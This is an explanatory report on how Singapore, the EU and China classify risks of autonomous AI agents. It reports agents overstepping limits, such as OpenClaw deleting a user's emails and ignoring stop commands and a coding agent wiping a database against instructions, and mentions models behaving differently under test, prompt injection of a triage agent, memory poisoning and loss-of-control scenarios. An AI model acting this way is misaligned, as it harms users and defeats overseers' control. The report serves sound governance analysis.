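# How governments classify the risks of autonomous AI agents

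## What an AI agent is and how its risks can be sorted

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to plan several steps and act through tools, towards a goal someone has set. Companies and private users use agents to write software, answer customers, make payments and sort email. Since January 2026, when Singapore launched a framework for agents, several governments have published lists of what can go wrong with them, levels of seriousness, or legal classes. These schemes are hard to compare because one starts from the part of the agent that fails and another from the job the agent does. A phrase such as "loss of control" can also cover a deleted database in one document but only a near-irreversible disaster in another.

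### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot takes in a prompt and returns text. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) traces the steps from chatbots to agents. Early chatbots had no memory or tools. Developers then connected models to outside documents, which let them look things up but not change anything. In an agent, the model becomes a controller that plans, calls a tool, takes in the result and repeats the cycle until it reaches the goal. If a patient asks a chatbot to move a dental appointment, it drafts a message for the patient to send. An agent can check the calendar, write to the dentist, read the reply and enter the new time.

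Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) lists the parts of an AI agent in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). A simple chatbot also has three of them: the model, the instructions (plain-language text that sets its role and limits) and memory (stored information from earlier sessions or outside sources). An agent adds planning, in which the model sets out a series of steps; tools, which let it write to files, control devices or carry out transactions; and protocols, the standard ways agents communicate with tools and each other. Developers usually put controls and activity logs around these parts.

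There is less agreement on which systems count as agents. Li and colleagues require an agent to keep a lasting state, make multi-step plans, use external tools and act without a person approving each step. IMDA would also count a system that needs human approval for every action, but places it at the low end of autonomy. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, also distinguishes agents from "agentic AI", which in *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* generally means several coordinated agents working over long periods. IMDA uses the phrase for a single agent too.

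### Action-space and autonomy

An agent's action-space is the range of actions its tools, credentials and permissions allow. Its autonomy is the degree to which it decides when and how to act without human approval. The two can vary separately. For example, an email assistant with permission to send messages might need approval for each one, or it might send them on its own.

The assistant's tools and its autonomy can vary independently. Suppose it must ask its owner before every action. If it can only label messages, a careless click by the owner results in a wrong label, but if it can also send and delete messages and pay invoices, the same click can cost the owner money. An assistant that can read, send and delete messages has more autonomy if it deletes whatever it classes as junk and the owner checks the log afterwards than if it asks before each deletion.

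IMDA describes four levels of human involvement: a person may approve every action, approve significant steps such as a payment, approve only critical steps such as deleting a database, or only observe and perhaps audit later. Instructions also matter, because a detailed procedure leaves an agent fewer choices than a request to use its judgment. A "computer use" agent operates a screen, mouse and keyboard as a person would. Its action-space is harder to define because its developer never drew up a short list of permitted tools.

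In IMDA's risk assessment, the scope of an agent's actions affects the impact of a failure, and the agent's autonomy affects how likely a failure is. This division is useful, but access to external systems appears under both impact and likelihood, because it gives an agent more to damage and exposes it to more attacks.

### Loss of control, misuse and cascading failure

Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside what its operators authorised and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) describes a small case from February 2026. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that works through chat applications, deleted hundreds of emails belonging to Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta. It kept going after she repeatedly told it, remotely, to stop, so she had to intervene physically. The OECD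 entry's summary is AI-generated, but 404 Media also reported the event in *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her Inbox*. Yue called it a "rookie mistake".

Whether an incident counts as loss of control depends on the definition. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task, describes it as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, backed by 29 national governments, reserves the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) applies the Code's definition and the one in the 2025 Safety Report to a coding system that wiped a production database against explicit instructions. The incident counts under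 the Code because the user could not reliably direct the system, but not under the Safety Report, because people easily regained control.

Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control instead of a single threshold. "Deviation" covers harm that is fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control covers great damage that people can still contain with great difficulty, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. They place the upper limit of deviation at about $1.4 billion of economic damage, a figure adapted from a US homeland-security assessment, and the inbox example falls far below it. The scale is rough because it rests on 12 scenarios from the literature and uses the same dollar estimate for both of its dimensions, severity and persistence.

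In misuse, a person deliberately uses an agent to do harm, and the agent may work exactly as that person wishes. *Governing AI Agents* (Mohanty, 2026) cites an espionage campaign, documented by the AI company Anthropic in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to find weaknesses, collect passwords and extract data with little human intervention. The remedy for misuse starts with the attacker, whereas loss of control calls for a better way to correct or stop the system. The evidence for the two risks still overlaps. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) notes that abilities such as persuasion and self-replication matter to both.

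In a cascading failure, an error in one agent or system spreads to others that depend on it. IMDA's example is a supply chain in which an agent invents a stock figure and later steps order far too much or too little. Such errors have more chances to start in longer tasks. An industry leader whom Mohanty interviewed described the negative impact as the probability of error multiplied by the number of steps, which is a fair approximation only when the product is small. If each step fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one failure in *n* steps is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 1% per step, that is about 18% over 20 steps and 63% over 100. Real errors are not independent, because a wrong figure early on makes later mistakes more likely and an agent that checks its work may catch some. The formula is therefore more reliable for showing that risk rises with the number of steps than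 for estimating how large the risk is.

One event can fall into all three categories. In February 2026 an outsider manipulated an AI agent that handled incoming reports for Cline, an open-source coding assistant, and was then able to publish a tampered version of Cline that installed OpenClaw on developers' machines without their consent. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) puts the number of downloads at about 4,000 in eight hours; The Hacker News (2026) quotes an advisory in which Cline's maintainers date the release to 17 February. The outsider acted on purpose, so this was misuse. The agent served somebody other than its operators, who did not stop it in time. That is loss of control under the broad European wording but hardly under the Safety Report's, since the tampered version was gone within the day. The fault also spread from one agent to people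 connected to it only by their reliance on the same software. A regulator could reasonably respond by pursuing the attacker, cutting the agent's permissions or securing the channel that delivered the software to users, and how the event is classified will tend to decide which comes first.

### Five ways to sort risk

No standard scheme exists for classifying the risks of AI agents. Mohanty suggests asking what the risks are, how they arise and who suffers from them. The OECD has proposed grouping AI systems by autonomy, adaptiveness, domain and scale of impact. In practice, governments have used five sorting rules, often several at once.

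Sorting risks by the component that fails helps engineers find what to repair, since a bad plan and an over-powerful tool need different fixes. But it doesn't measure the damage, and the parties may disagree about which component failed. In December 2025, for example, a system at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, had a 13-hour disruption. According to Greenberg (2026), the Financial Times reported that Kiro, an AI coding agent, had chosen to delete and recreate the environment it was working in, while AWS blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls. The first account places the fault in the agent's planning and the second in the permissions people gave it, and both could be true.

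A list of harms, such as Singapore's, starts instead from the outcome, which might be leaked data, a wrong payment or an unfair refusal. Such a list is easy to use because victims and existing regulators recognise these harms at once. But it gives little information about causes, because the loss of Yue's emails would have been the same harm if a thief had deleted them.

The EU's AI Act classifies risk partly by use. This accounts for the stakes, because the same error rate matters more in hiring than in tidying notes. Sorting by use works poorly for general assistants, whose users pick a new purpose with every request, and it can miss behaviour that nobody intended. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) argues that tiered and application-specific rules mainly address foreseeable misuse and safety failures, not autonomous behaviour that emerges unplanned.

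Sorting by the model's capability, as the EU also does for the most powerful general-purpose models, lets a government act before anyone has built an agent on the model. But it leaves out everything the deployer adds, such as permission to delete a database, which can make even a less capable model risky.

Capability is also difficult to measure. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight properties relevant to loss of control, among them strategic deception and self-preservation, and judged the overall case "weakly plausible". This grade describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control, and it covers systems available up to mid-2025, which newer ones have since surpassed. The main weakness was that results from artificial settings may not carry over to real use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev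 and colleagues, 2026) adds that some models can now recognise a test and behave differently in it. Because of such limits, Stix and colleagues focused on what people can set directly: where a system runs, what resources it can reach and what it is allowed to do.

The fifth rule sorts risks by who holds the decision: a person, the agent, or the agent until a person steps in. China's agent policy sorts partly in this way. The rule shows where responsibility lies, and it is the best of the five at catching what Uuk and colleagues, following the Safety Report, call passive loss of control, in which people hand over more and more decisions until they can no longer oversee them in practice. Its weakness is that formal approval may mean very little. IMDA warns of automation bias (trusting a machine's output too readily) and of fatigue among people who must approve a constant stream of requests.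 Errors can get through even when a person holds the decision, as in Amazon's account of a series of outages on its retail website in March 2026. The company said that only one incident had directly involved AI tools, and that an engineer had acted on inaccurate advice, according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*.

### Taxonomy and tier, guidance and law

A risk taxonomy classifies what can go wrong, while a risk tier is a level of seriousness that determines how much someone must do about it. Casper and colleagues offer a taxonomy of ten agent hazards and match each to a principle. For actions that nobody can trace, for instance, the principle is a verifiable identity for every agent. The taxonomy shows which kind of control is relevant, but not how strict that control should be for a particular agent.

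Risk tiers attach duties to each level of risk. Dayos, a Singapore automation company whose case IMDA describes, scored each type of internal IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. In the first tier, which covers 60% of requests, the agent handles password resets and similar tasks without an engineer, subject to audits every two weeks. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer must approve the repair. The agent does not touch the last 10%, which includes security changes. An unauthorised action could occur in any of these tiers, but the amount of checking differs. The three degrees of Stix and colleagues rank outcomes by severity without attaching duties to them, so they are not yet tiers in this sense.

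Governments' schemes also differ in whether they are legally binding. Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) presents its framework as guidance in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, so a company that disregards it breaks no law by doing so. The EU AI Act is a law that companies within its scope must follow. Surveys often group binding and non-binding documents together, which can make agreement among them look firmer than it is. *Mind the Gap* (2026), for example, covers binding statutes, regulators' advice and private documents from four continents. Authorities in Singapore and China both recommend "least privilege", the practice of giving an agent only the access its task requires, but Casper and colleagues noted in July 2026 that it was not yet an enforceable regulation. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) finds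 that loss of control, by contrast, already appears in two laws, the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, as well as in China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0.

### Two meanings of "sandbox"

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which a regulator lets a firm test a product under agreed limits, sometimes with relaxed rules. Engineers also use "sandbox" for an isolated computer setup in which an agent can run code without affecting any other system. IMDA uses the technical sense when it contrasts agents that have only "sandboxed" tools with agents that can reach internal or external systems. "Test environment" is a clearer name for a setup used for testing. A company can run an agent in a test environment without telling any regulator, while an agent in a regulatory sandbox may deal with real customers and money.

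## Singapore: risks sorted by component, harm and permission

IMDA wrote its framework for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. It published version 1.0 on 22 January 2026 and version 1.5 on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated the text again on 5 June. Both versions sort risks by the component where a fault starts and by the harm that follows. Neither list shows how serious a risk is for a particular agent, which depends mostly on the agent's permissions: what it may read, change or send, and when it must ask a person first.

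### Faults and harms

IMDA considers the risks familiar, because agents are software built on language models and inherit the weaknesses of both, but the risks appear in new places. When planning, the model may misread what the user wants, produce a plan that cannot work, or drift from an earlier plan. When using tools, it may call one that doesn't exist, choose the wrong one, or give a tool the wrong input. Tools also bring outside text into the agent, so an attacker can use prompt injection, hiding instructions in a web page or file, to get the agent to hand over data. Protocols also expose agents to attack. If a company connects its agent to an untrusted server through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to tools, code on that server can copy out the user's data.

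The list of harms has five entries:

- Erroneous actions are plain mistakes, such as an appointment on the wrong date or flawed code.
- Unauthorised actions fall outside the agent's permitted scope, for instance when it skips an approval that company policy requires.
- Biased or unfair actions include unfair choices of suppliers, grant recipients or job candidates.
- Data breaches cover leaks of sensitive data and wrongful changes to it, whether an attacker causes them or the agent fails to recognise the data as sensitive.
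- Disruption to connected systems ranges from deleting a production codebase to flooding another service with requests.

These categories overlap. An agent that deletes a codebase without asking has acted without authority, has probably made a mistake, and has disrupted a connected system. The overlap hardly matters for a checklist, because a deployer needs to think of the case under only one heading. It would matter for incident statistics, because two companies could file the same deletion differently. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) contrasts this sorting by the consequences of malfunction with the EU's risk tiers. None of the five harms has a level of seriousness or a duty attached to it.

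IMDA broadened what it counts as a cascade between the January and May versions. Its supply-chain example ends with the wrong stock in the warehouse in both versions. In the January version, one agent's invented stock figure misleads other agents. In the May version, the mistake spreads from one step to later steps, so a single agent on a long task can also produce a cascade.

Version 1.5 also lists more things that can go wrong when agents interact. In agent sprawl, a company creates agents faster than it keeps track of them. Miscoordination occurs when agents on the same task interpret the user's intent differently and work towards different goals. Agents with different goals can also conflict, as when a customer-support agent offers refunds to close complaints quickly and a revenue-protection agent blocks the larger ones. In collusion, pricing agents at rival firms watch each other's prices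 and settle on higher ones without being told to. Researchers have studied this in simpler pricing algorithms and are now studying it in agents built on language models. Emergent behaviour is group behaviour that testing each agent alone would not predict.

IMDA notes that researchers are still working out whether groups of agents bring different kinds of risk or mainly more of the existing ones. A deployer can register its own agents centrally and give them compatible goals. It can do much less about collusion with a competitor's agent, because it cannot inspect the competitor's system.

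### From a list to a judgement

For judging a proposed use, IMDA lists five factors that affect the impact of a failure and five that affect its likelihood. It gives a pair of contrasting examples for most of them.

| Factor | Affects | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain and use | Impact | Summarising internal meetings | Executing financial transactions |
| Sensitive data | Impact | Public information only | Personal customer data, especially if the agent's memory keeps it between sessions |
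| Access to external systems | Impact | Isolated or internal tools | Sending data to third parties' services |
| Scope of actions | Impact | Reading a database | Writing to it |
| Reversibility | Impact | Scheduling a meeting | Emailing people outside the company |
| Autonomy | Likelihood | Following a set procedure | Choosing every step |
| Task complexity | Likelihood | Pulling action points from a transcript | Applying a nuanced data-sharing policy |
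| Exposure to external systems | Likelihood | A knowledge base run by trusted staff | The open web |
| Outside supplier | Likelihood | An agent built in-house | A vendor's agent with limited transparency |
| System complexity | Likelihood | One agent working in sequence | Several agents deciding together |

Version 1.5 added the last two rows, along with the point that a change may be hard to undo because it triggers obligations, such as a contract or a sale. For example, a company that deletes a mistaken order from its own database may still owe the supplier.

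The framework has no scale, weights or cut-off for these factors, so two companies could both follow it and still rate the same agent differently. The published case studies show companies filling this gap in their own ways. Dayos, the automation company with three tiers of IT requests, also considered whether a person could realistically review each step. IMDA's factors do not include this but probably should, since an approval rule is of little use if nobody has time to apply it. MSD, a drug company with 75,000 employees, instead defined five levels of agency. Agents at the low levels go through a light review, while those at higher levels may need an enterprise architecture review and testing.

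Some proposals should fail this assessment, since IMDA advises that ordinary software with fixed steps may serve some tasks better than an agent. For proposals that pass, the organisation decides whether it can accept the risk that remains after its controls.

### When a person must approve

IMDA's four levels of human involvement run from approval of every action to observation alone, but a company doesn't have to choose one level for the whole agent. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, uses different levels for different types of action. It can read files without approval but needs approval to edit them, which lapses at the end of the session. Approval to run a system command can last for the whole project, but CodeBuddy needs approval again if a later command looks suspicious. For example, a developer's approval of a command that fetches documentation no longer applies if the agent later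 adds an instruction to write an unexpected file. Users can loosen the settings for a prototype and tighten them for a project that touches live systems.

IMDA recommends checkpoints before high-stakes or irreversible actions, when an agent behaves unusually, and wherever a user has set a limit. Irreversible actions include permanent deletions, payments and sent messages. A delivery route twice the median length would count as unusual. MDDI (2026) was firmer in a parliamentary reply on 6 May, saying that organisations should not let high-stakes or irreversible actions happen without human review. Taken literally, this would require a person to review every email a customer-service agent sends. Few companies would want an agent that needed so much review, and IMDA accepts that continuous oversight of everything becomes impractical at scale. Neither body has explained which irreversible actions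 are minor enough to go ahead without review.

Version 1.5 adds ways to find out whether reviewers are still checking what they approve. A company can track how often reviewers reject or change what the agent proposes, and how long they take. A low rejection rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping, but a reliable agent would also produce one. A company could tell the two apart by adding known errors to the queue and seeing whether reviewers catch them. IMDA also recommends that the system refuse an action by default when the approver can't be reached.

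### Structural limits before prompts

The most important advice in version 1.5 is to put limits in the system around the model before relying on instructions to it. A company that doesn't want an agent to use a tool should block the tool, since the model may fail to follow an instruction or an attacker may get it to ignore one. If the agent must follow a procedure, the developer should build the steps into the workflow. IMDA makes an exception for risks that are hard to capture in fixed rules, such as harmful content, because another model may filter them better.

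In a May 2026 case study, IMDA applied this approach to OpenClaw, the assistant that deleted Summer Yue's emails. No one would have had to stop the assistant if it had lacked permission to delete them. IMDA advised companies to keep OpenClaw off devices that hold sensitive data, split its work among several narrow agents, and enforce human approval through system controls where possible.

Other controls follow from the list of components. For planning, a developer can have the agent restate the task and ask for clarification before it starts. Tools should accept only strictly formatted input and have only the access the task needs. Agents should connect only to MCP servers on an approved list, and should exchange structured messages instead of free text, which makes it harder for a stray instruction to pass between them. Each agent should have its own verifiable identity, tied to a person,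 a department or a supervising agent, and nobody should be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. IMDA's main way of addressing agent sprawl is a central register of these identities.

Companies should then test whole workflows and release agents gradually. GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital government services, did this with its own coding assistants from October 2025. It began with its own employees, on low-risk systems and without MCP connections, and used that period to build central logging and a list of approved servers. The next phase extends access to developers in other agencies and later to contractors.

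The case study from Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, shows how much a structural limit can restrict an agent. The agent runs the monthly payroll: it calculates pay and compulsory contributions, checks expense claims, compares account details and pays salaries. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential as a mandate for that month only. The credential fixes which employee records the agent may use, the contribution rates and the limits on expense claims. It also caps the total bank transfer at base salaries plus a margin.

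Salaries, identity numbers and bank details stay inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of hardware that other software cannot read. The agent sees only reference codes and general reasons for any problem with a claim. The sealed area checks every action against the mandate and blocks any that the mandate does not allow. A tamper-proof log records each step, including blocked ones.

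This is strong protection against two of IMDA's five harms, unauthorised actions and data breaches. An attacker who hijacks the agent cannot make it reveal salaries it never held. The protection is weaker against ordinary error. If the agent accepts a false expense claim below the limit, the payment goes through because it falls within the mandate. The controls also don't catch mistakes the director made in the mandate itself. The director approves the mandate once at the start of the month instead of approving each payment, which means fewer requests but makes more depend on that one approval. Neither Terminal 3 nor Dayos reports error rates. IMDA's case studies come from companies that volunteered them, so they are better evidence that a control is feasible than that it works.

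### GovTech's register of capabilities

For a fuller list of controls, IMDA refers readers to the older *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework* (ARC), which GovTech Singapore's Responsible AI team first released in July 2025. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) sets out the full method. ARC also covers components and the design of the whole system, but its distinctive starting point is what an agent can do by itself, such as run code, make payments or manage files. Khoo and colleagues list 13 such capabilities. They analyse capabilities rather than tools because several tools may do the same job, one tool may do many, and a rule for a particular tool goes out of date when developers replace that tool.

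Each risk in ARC's register combines a source, a way of failing and a resulting hazard. The source is a component, a design choice or a capability. The failure may lie with the agent, an outsider who manipulates it, or a faulty tool. Khoo and colleagues attach controls to these risks at three levels. Organisations that use ARC must adopt Level 0 controls, should adopt or adapt Level 1 controls, and should consider Level 2 controls for high-risk systems.

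The draft register lists four risks for the capability to manage files and data: unintentionally deleting or overwriting data, overloading a database, exposing sensitive data, and obeying malicious instructions hidden in a file. It has three controls for deletion. Two are at Level 1: denying the agent write access unless strictly necessary, and requiring human approval for destructive changes. The only Level 0 control is keeping old versions or recoverable copies. This makes a deletion reversible, which reduces its impact but not its likelihood. It is a sensible minimum because it still works when the agent needs write access and the approver is tired. However, its wording covers only managed object stores, a kind of cloud file storage, while the risk also includes database tables.

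Whether a company needs these controls depends on how it scores each risk. Khoo and colleagues illustrate this with Vibe Coder, an imaginary agent that builds web applications for people who cannot program. They rate the impact of deletion at 3 out of 5, because the application is only deployed to a staging area for trials, and the likelihood at 4, because Replit, a real coding tool, had already caused such a deletion. The imaginary company addresses any risk that scores at least 3 on both, which includes deletion. If it raised its impact threshold to 4, deletion would fall below the threshold and ARC would no longer require explicit controls for it.

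ARC is more exact than IMDA's framework, but it also lets the deployer set the deciding number. The published register lists 46 risks, yet Khoo and colleagues count 48 that apply to Vibe Coder and cite risks numbered 53 and 54 for their other example, a research assistant. The examples and the register presumably come from different drafts. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated the approach empirically.

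### Problems in the model itself

IMDA's framework has no heading for loss of control. It covers everyday cases through its category of unauthorised actions, which includes an agent exceeding its scope, and its advice on taking a malfunctioning agent offline. That is enough for a case such as an agent deleting an inbox, but it helps much less with a frontier model that conceals what it is doing or resists shutdown, because that problem exists before any customer deploys the model. ARC lists a poorly aligned model as a risk, but its controls are those available to a customer, such as comparing several models before deployment and logging their inputs and outputs.

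IMDA's testing advice has a similar limit. IMDA treats an agent's behaviour as partly random, so it recommends many repeated tests on varied data to catch rare failures. This works better for an unreliable agent than for one that recognises a test and behaves differently in it, although IMDA's advice to make the test setting as close as possible to real use should help. IMDA also warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions, yet one of IMDA's sample controls is to log that reasoning for the user to check.

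A deployer could not fix most of this even if the framework called for it. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper based on talks with more than 20 members of Singapore's legal community, explains that model developers are usually best placed to shape an agent's underlying behaviour but know little about its eventual use. Companies further along the chain know how the agent will be used but have fewer chances to change its behaviour. IMDA wrote the framework for those companies, and matching duties for model developers would have to come from elsewhere.

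### Why Singapore chose guidance

Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, admitted at the launch that the framework was less developed than the government would like. According to The Star's *Singapore launches framework to safeguard against rogue AI agents* (2026), Teo thought it was better to state some expectations than none while organisations were still designing their agents. The government also wanted foreign providers with clients in Singapore to know what it expected of them.

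In October 2025, MDDI (2025) told parliament that many agent risks extend existing ones, so existing rules and the principle of human accountability already apply to them. This is part of the case for guidance over law. At the launch, MDDI described its approach as practical and balanced, with guardrails that leave space for innovation.

Members of parliament have since asked several times what would make the government go further, but MDDI has not named a threshold in its replies. Sylvia Lim asked in May 2026 what would turn the voluntary code into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors, and MDDI answered that uses and safeguards were still evolving. In July, MDDI (2026) told Alex Yeo that the need for regulation depends on how people deploy a technology, what harm it may do and whether existing measures deal with that harm. It added that guidelines for particular sectors give regulators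 useful feedback for future policy. When Cai Yinzhou asked in August what standard of care applies to deployers and whether requirements would become mandatory, MDDI (2026) pointed to the framework and its July answer.

There is a fair argument for waiting. Fixed rules could lock in the wrong safeguards, and Teo conceded in July that the risks of agents were "honestly not completely well understood" (Young, 2026, *Risks of autonomous AI agents not yet fully understood*). It is less clear how the government would learn that existing measures had failed. Companies that follow the framework keep detailed logs, but the framework is voluntary, so it cannot oblige them to report an incident to anyone.

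### The laws that still bind a deployer

Singapore has no law that directly regulates AI, according to JD Supra's *AI Watch*. A company that acts through an agent must still obey general laws, and the clearest example is the Personal Data Protection Act. In June 2026 the data protection regulator proposed advisory guidelines on generative AI, under which the company that deploys a system is primarily responsible for complying with the Act. Latham & Watkins' *Singapore AI Guidance* (2026) explains that such a company would have to limit personal data to what its purpose requires and protect new kinds of data, including records of an agent's activity.

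Other statutes apply depending on what the agent does. Employers that use AI in hiring will have to meet the fairness requirements of the Workplace Fairness Act, which MDDI still described as upcoming in July 2026. The Online Criminal Harms Act lets the police disrupt scams that use AI, and a separate election law covers manipulated content about candidates. Teo has said that consumer protection law applies however a company provides its service, but that it was "too early" to settle liability for the agent itself (Singapore Law Watch, *Singapore unveils new framework to rein in risks of autonomous AI agents*). Finance and health authorities have so far used guidelines.

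For most other losses, a victim would turn to private law. MDDI (2026) confirmed in May that courts can apply contract and tort law to harm from language models. Suppose a retailer's agent cancels a customer's order by mistake, then floods a courier's booking system with requests while trying to fix the error. The customer can rely on the contract with the retailer, but the courier's other clients have no such contract and would probably have to sue for negligence. They would need to show that the retailer owed them a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused their loss, and that the loss was not too remote. The model, the tools and the agent may come from three different companies, and the evidence may be costly to obtain or protected as a trade secret.

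Most of the working group behind IMDA's discussion paper thought that existing law could handle many such cases, perhaps with some adaptation. They were less sure about cases where an agent causes harm nobody foresaw even though every company involved took proper precautions. The victim may then get nothing under negligence law, because no one was at fault. Rajah & Tann's *IMDA Issues Discussion Paper on Allocation of Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* notes that Singapore's product liability laws don't cover losses from AI, and that the group advised against extending them without further study. Under strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, victims wouldn't have to argue over who caused what. The group worried that it could also make companies liable without clear limits and give other people less reason to take care, and it left the question open.

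## China: decision authority, sector tiers and a national risk list

China has two main documents on the risks of agents, neither of which is a law. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, issued the Implementation Opinions on agents on 8 May 2026 with the national planning commission and the industry ministry. This policy sorts decisions by who may make them and sectors by how sensitive they are. On 14 September, TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published a much longer list of risks in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). The Framework covers all kinds of AI but now has separate entries for agents. A mandatory safety standard for agents is being drafted and is due by about the end of 2027.

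The Opinions promote agents at least as much as they restrain them. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, which includes a full translation, sums up the approach as "deploy first, govern along the way". The three agencies want more agents in 19 areas, including factories, banks, hospitals and courts. They were following an August 2025 State Council plan that aims for more than 70% adoption of agents, smart devices and similar applications by 2027. The government also treats agents as a strategic industry. About two weeks before the Opinions, a government office blocked a foreign takeover of the agent company Manus, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. These aims give the government a reason to keep its general rules loose, and the agencies left most of the detail to later standards and to each sector's regulators.

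### Three kinds of decision

The Opinions distinguish between decisions that only the user may make, decisions an agent may make with the user's authorisation, and decisions it may make alone. The agent must not go beyond what the user authorised. Users keep the right to know what the agent decides by itself and have the final say over those decisions.

The agencies don't assign specific decisions to the three groups. Geopolitechs lists questions this leaves to product designers, such as whether an agent may place orders, make payments, delete files or approve loans. One designer might let a phone assistant sort photos alone, pay a bill once its owner authorises the payment, and never sign a loan agreement. Another might let it pay small bills alone, and the Opinions contain no rule for deciding which designer is right.

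IMDA's four levels of human involvement resemble this approach, but the company that deploys the agent chooses the level. Reserving some decisions for the user is stricter. Taken literally, it would bar users from handing over those decisions even if they wanted to. This would help against passive loss of control, the gradual handover of decisions to agents.

The rule on authorisation is easier to get around because the Opinions don't specify how narrow an authorisation must be or when it expires. An app could ask for permission to do everything when the user first opens it, and one tap would then let the agent make all the decisions that need authorisation on its own. Tencent's coding agent uses a narrower authorisation, and its permission to edit files lapses at the end of each session.

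It is also hard for a user to have the final say over something the agent has already done. A user can reverse a decision to move a meeting, but not a sent email and often not a completed payment. For irreversible actions, the user has to be able to step in beforehand, so a cautious designer would not let the agent take them alone. The final say also depends on a stop command that works. When Summer Yue tried to stop OpenClaw from deleting her emails, it carried on. The agencies do call for better tools to detect, interrupt, block and reverse improper behaviour, and for records that let people trace an agent's actions in important settings.

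All these rights belong to the user, who may not be the person the decision affects. If a bank's agent turns down a loan, the user is presumably the bank, so this part of the policy gives the applicant no right to know or to overrule.

### Sensitive sectors and everyday uses

The Opinions also sort agents by sector and potential effects. For "sensitive sectors and key industries", CAC and the sector's own regulator decide which uses are permissible. They can require testing, recalls and filing, in which a company registers its product with the authorities. For lower-risk fields such as entertainment and office work, the agencies rely on companies to assess themselves and report information, on app platforms' rules, and on industry self-regulation.

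The Opinions don't list the sensitive sectors. The agencies support mandatory standards for healthcare, transport, media and public security, and Geopolitechs also expects strict treatment of finance, energy, government services and the courts. That is a reasonable guess, since a mistaken credit decision can do serious harm. But a company that builds a credit-approval agent can't tell from the Opinions whether finance counts as sensitive, and needs its regulator to decide.

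The sector tiers are independent of the three kinds of decision. A hospital agent that asks a doctor before every step would probably fall into the stricter tier, while an office assistant that deletes files without asking would fall into the lighter one. This makes sense to the extent that mistakes in hospitals do more harm, but it leaves agents with very wide permissions, including the kind that deleted Yue's emails, in the lighter tier. The Opinions also don't specify whether a general assistant changes tier when a user goes from planning a holiday to asking it to interpret a blood test.

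Recalls may also be difficult, because a provider can immediately withdraw an agent that runs on its own servers but not software that people have already downloaded. TC260 acknowledges that developers of open-source models cannot repair every copy and that users can remove the safety mechanisms. This matters particularly in China, where developers have increasingly promoted models that anyone can download.

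In the lighter tier, the agencies hope to influence companies partly through their reputations. They want independent testers to publish results that help users choose an agent, and industry bodies to run voluntary credit ratings that penalise companies for hiding defects or luring people into purchases. They also want to prevent agents from encouraging addiction or emotional dependence among children and older people. None of Singapore's five harms covers addiction or emotional dependence, probably because IMDA was thinking mainly of agents that companies use for work.

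### The national risk list

TC260 wrote Framework 3.0 under CAC's guidance, with help from research institutes and companies, according to the official notice in Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework divides risks into three classes. Inherent risks are weaknesses in models, algorithms, data and computing facilities. Application risks arise when AI fails in use or somebody misuses it. Derivative risks are effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics, which TC260 says may include AI escaping human control.

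This list is much wider than Singapore's. The South Korean news site OhmyNews points out in *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* that it includes cognitive warfare, damage to cultural diversity, and "information cocoons", in which people see only what already suits them. TC260 even counts export controls as an inherent risk, because certain countries could cut off supplies of chips, software and services. That entry fits this class poorly because an embargo is not a weakness in a model or its data, and China's technology disputes with the United States explain its inclusion better than any feature of AI does.

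Version 3.0 is the first to give agents and "embodied AI", such as robots and self-driving vehicles, their own headings. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng explains that what agents do in software now has effects in the physical world. TC260 lists four risks for agents:

- Identity and permissions: someone steals an agent's credentials, impersonates it or gives it too much access, and the agent then uses tools or data that should be off limits.
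- Reasoning and planning: the agent misunderstands what the user wants, strays from the task, or pursues a goal that an attacker has slipped in.
- Tool calls: an attacker tampers with a tool or with the data it returns, or the agent overloads a resource.
- Memory: the agent keeps information it shouldn't, remembers it wrongly or leaks it, or an attacker plants false entries.

TC260's list, like IMDA's list of faults, follows the parts of the agent, but it also has separate entries for identity and memory. Memory deserves a separate entry because an attack on it can do damage much later. A legal commentary, Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*, gives the example of an attacker who plants a false refund policy in a memory shared by several customer-service agents, which then pay refunds based on that policy.

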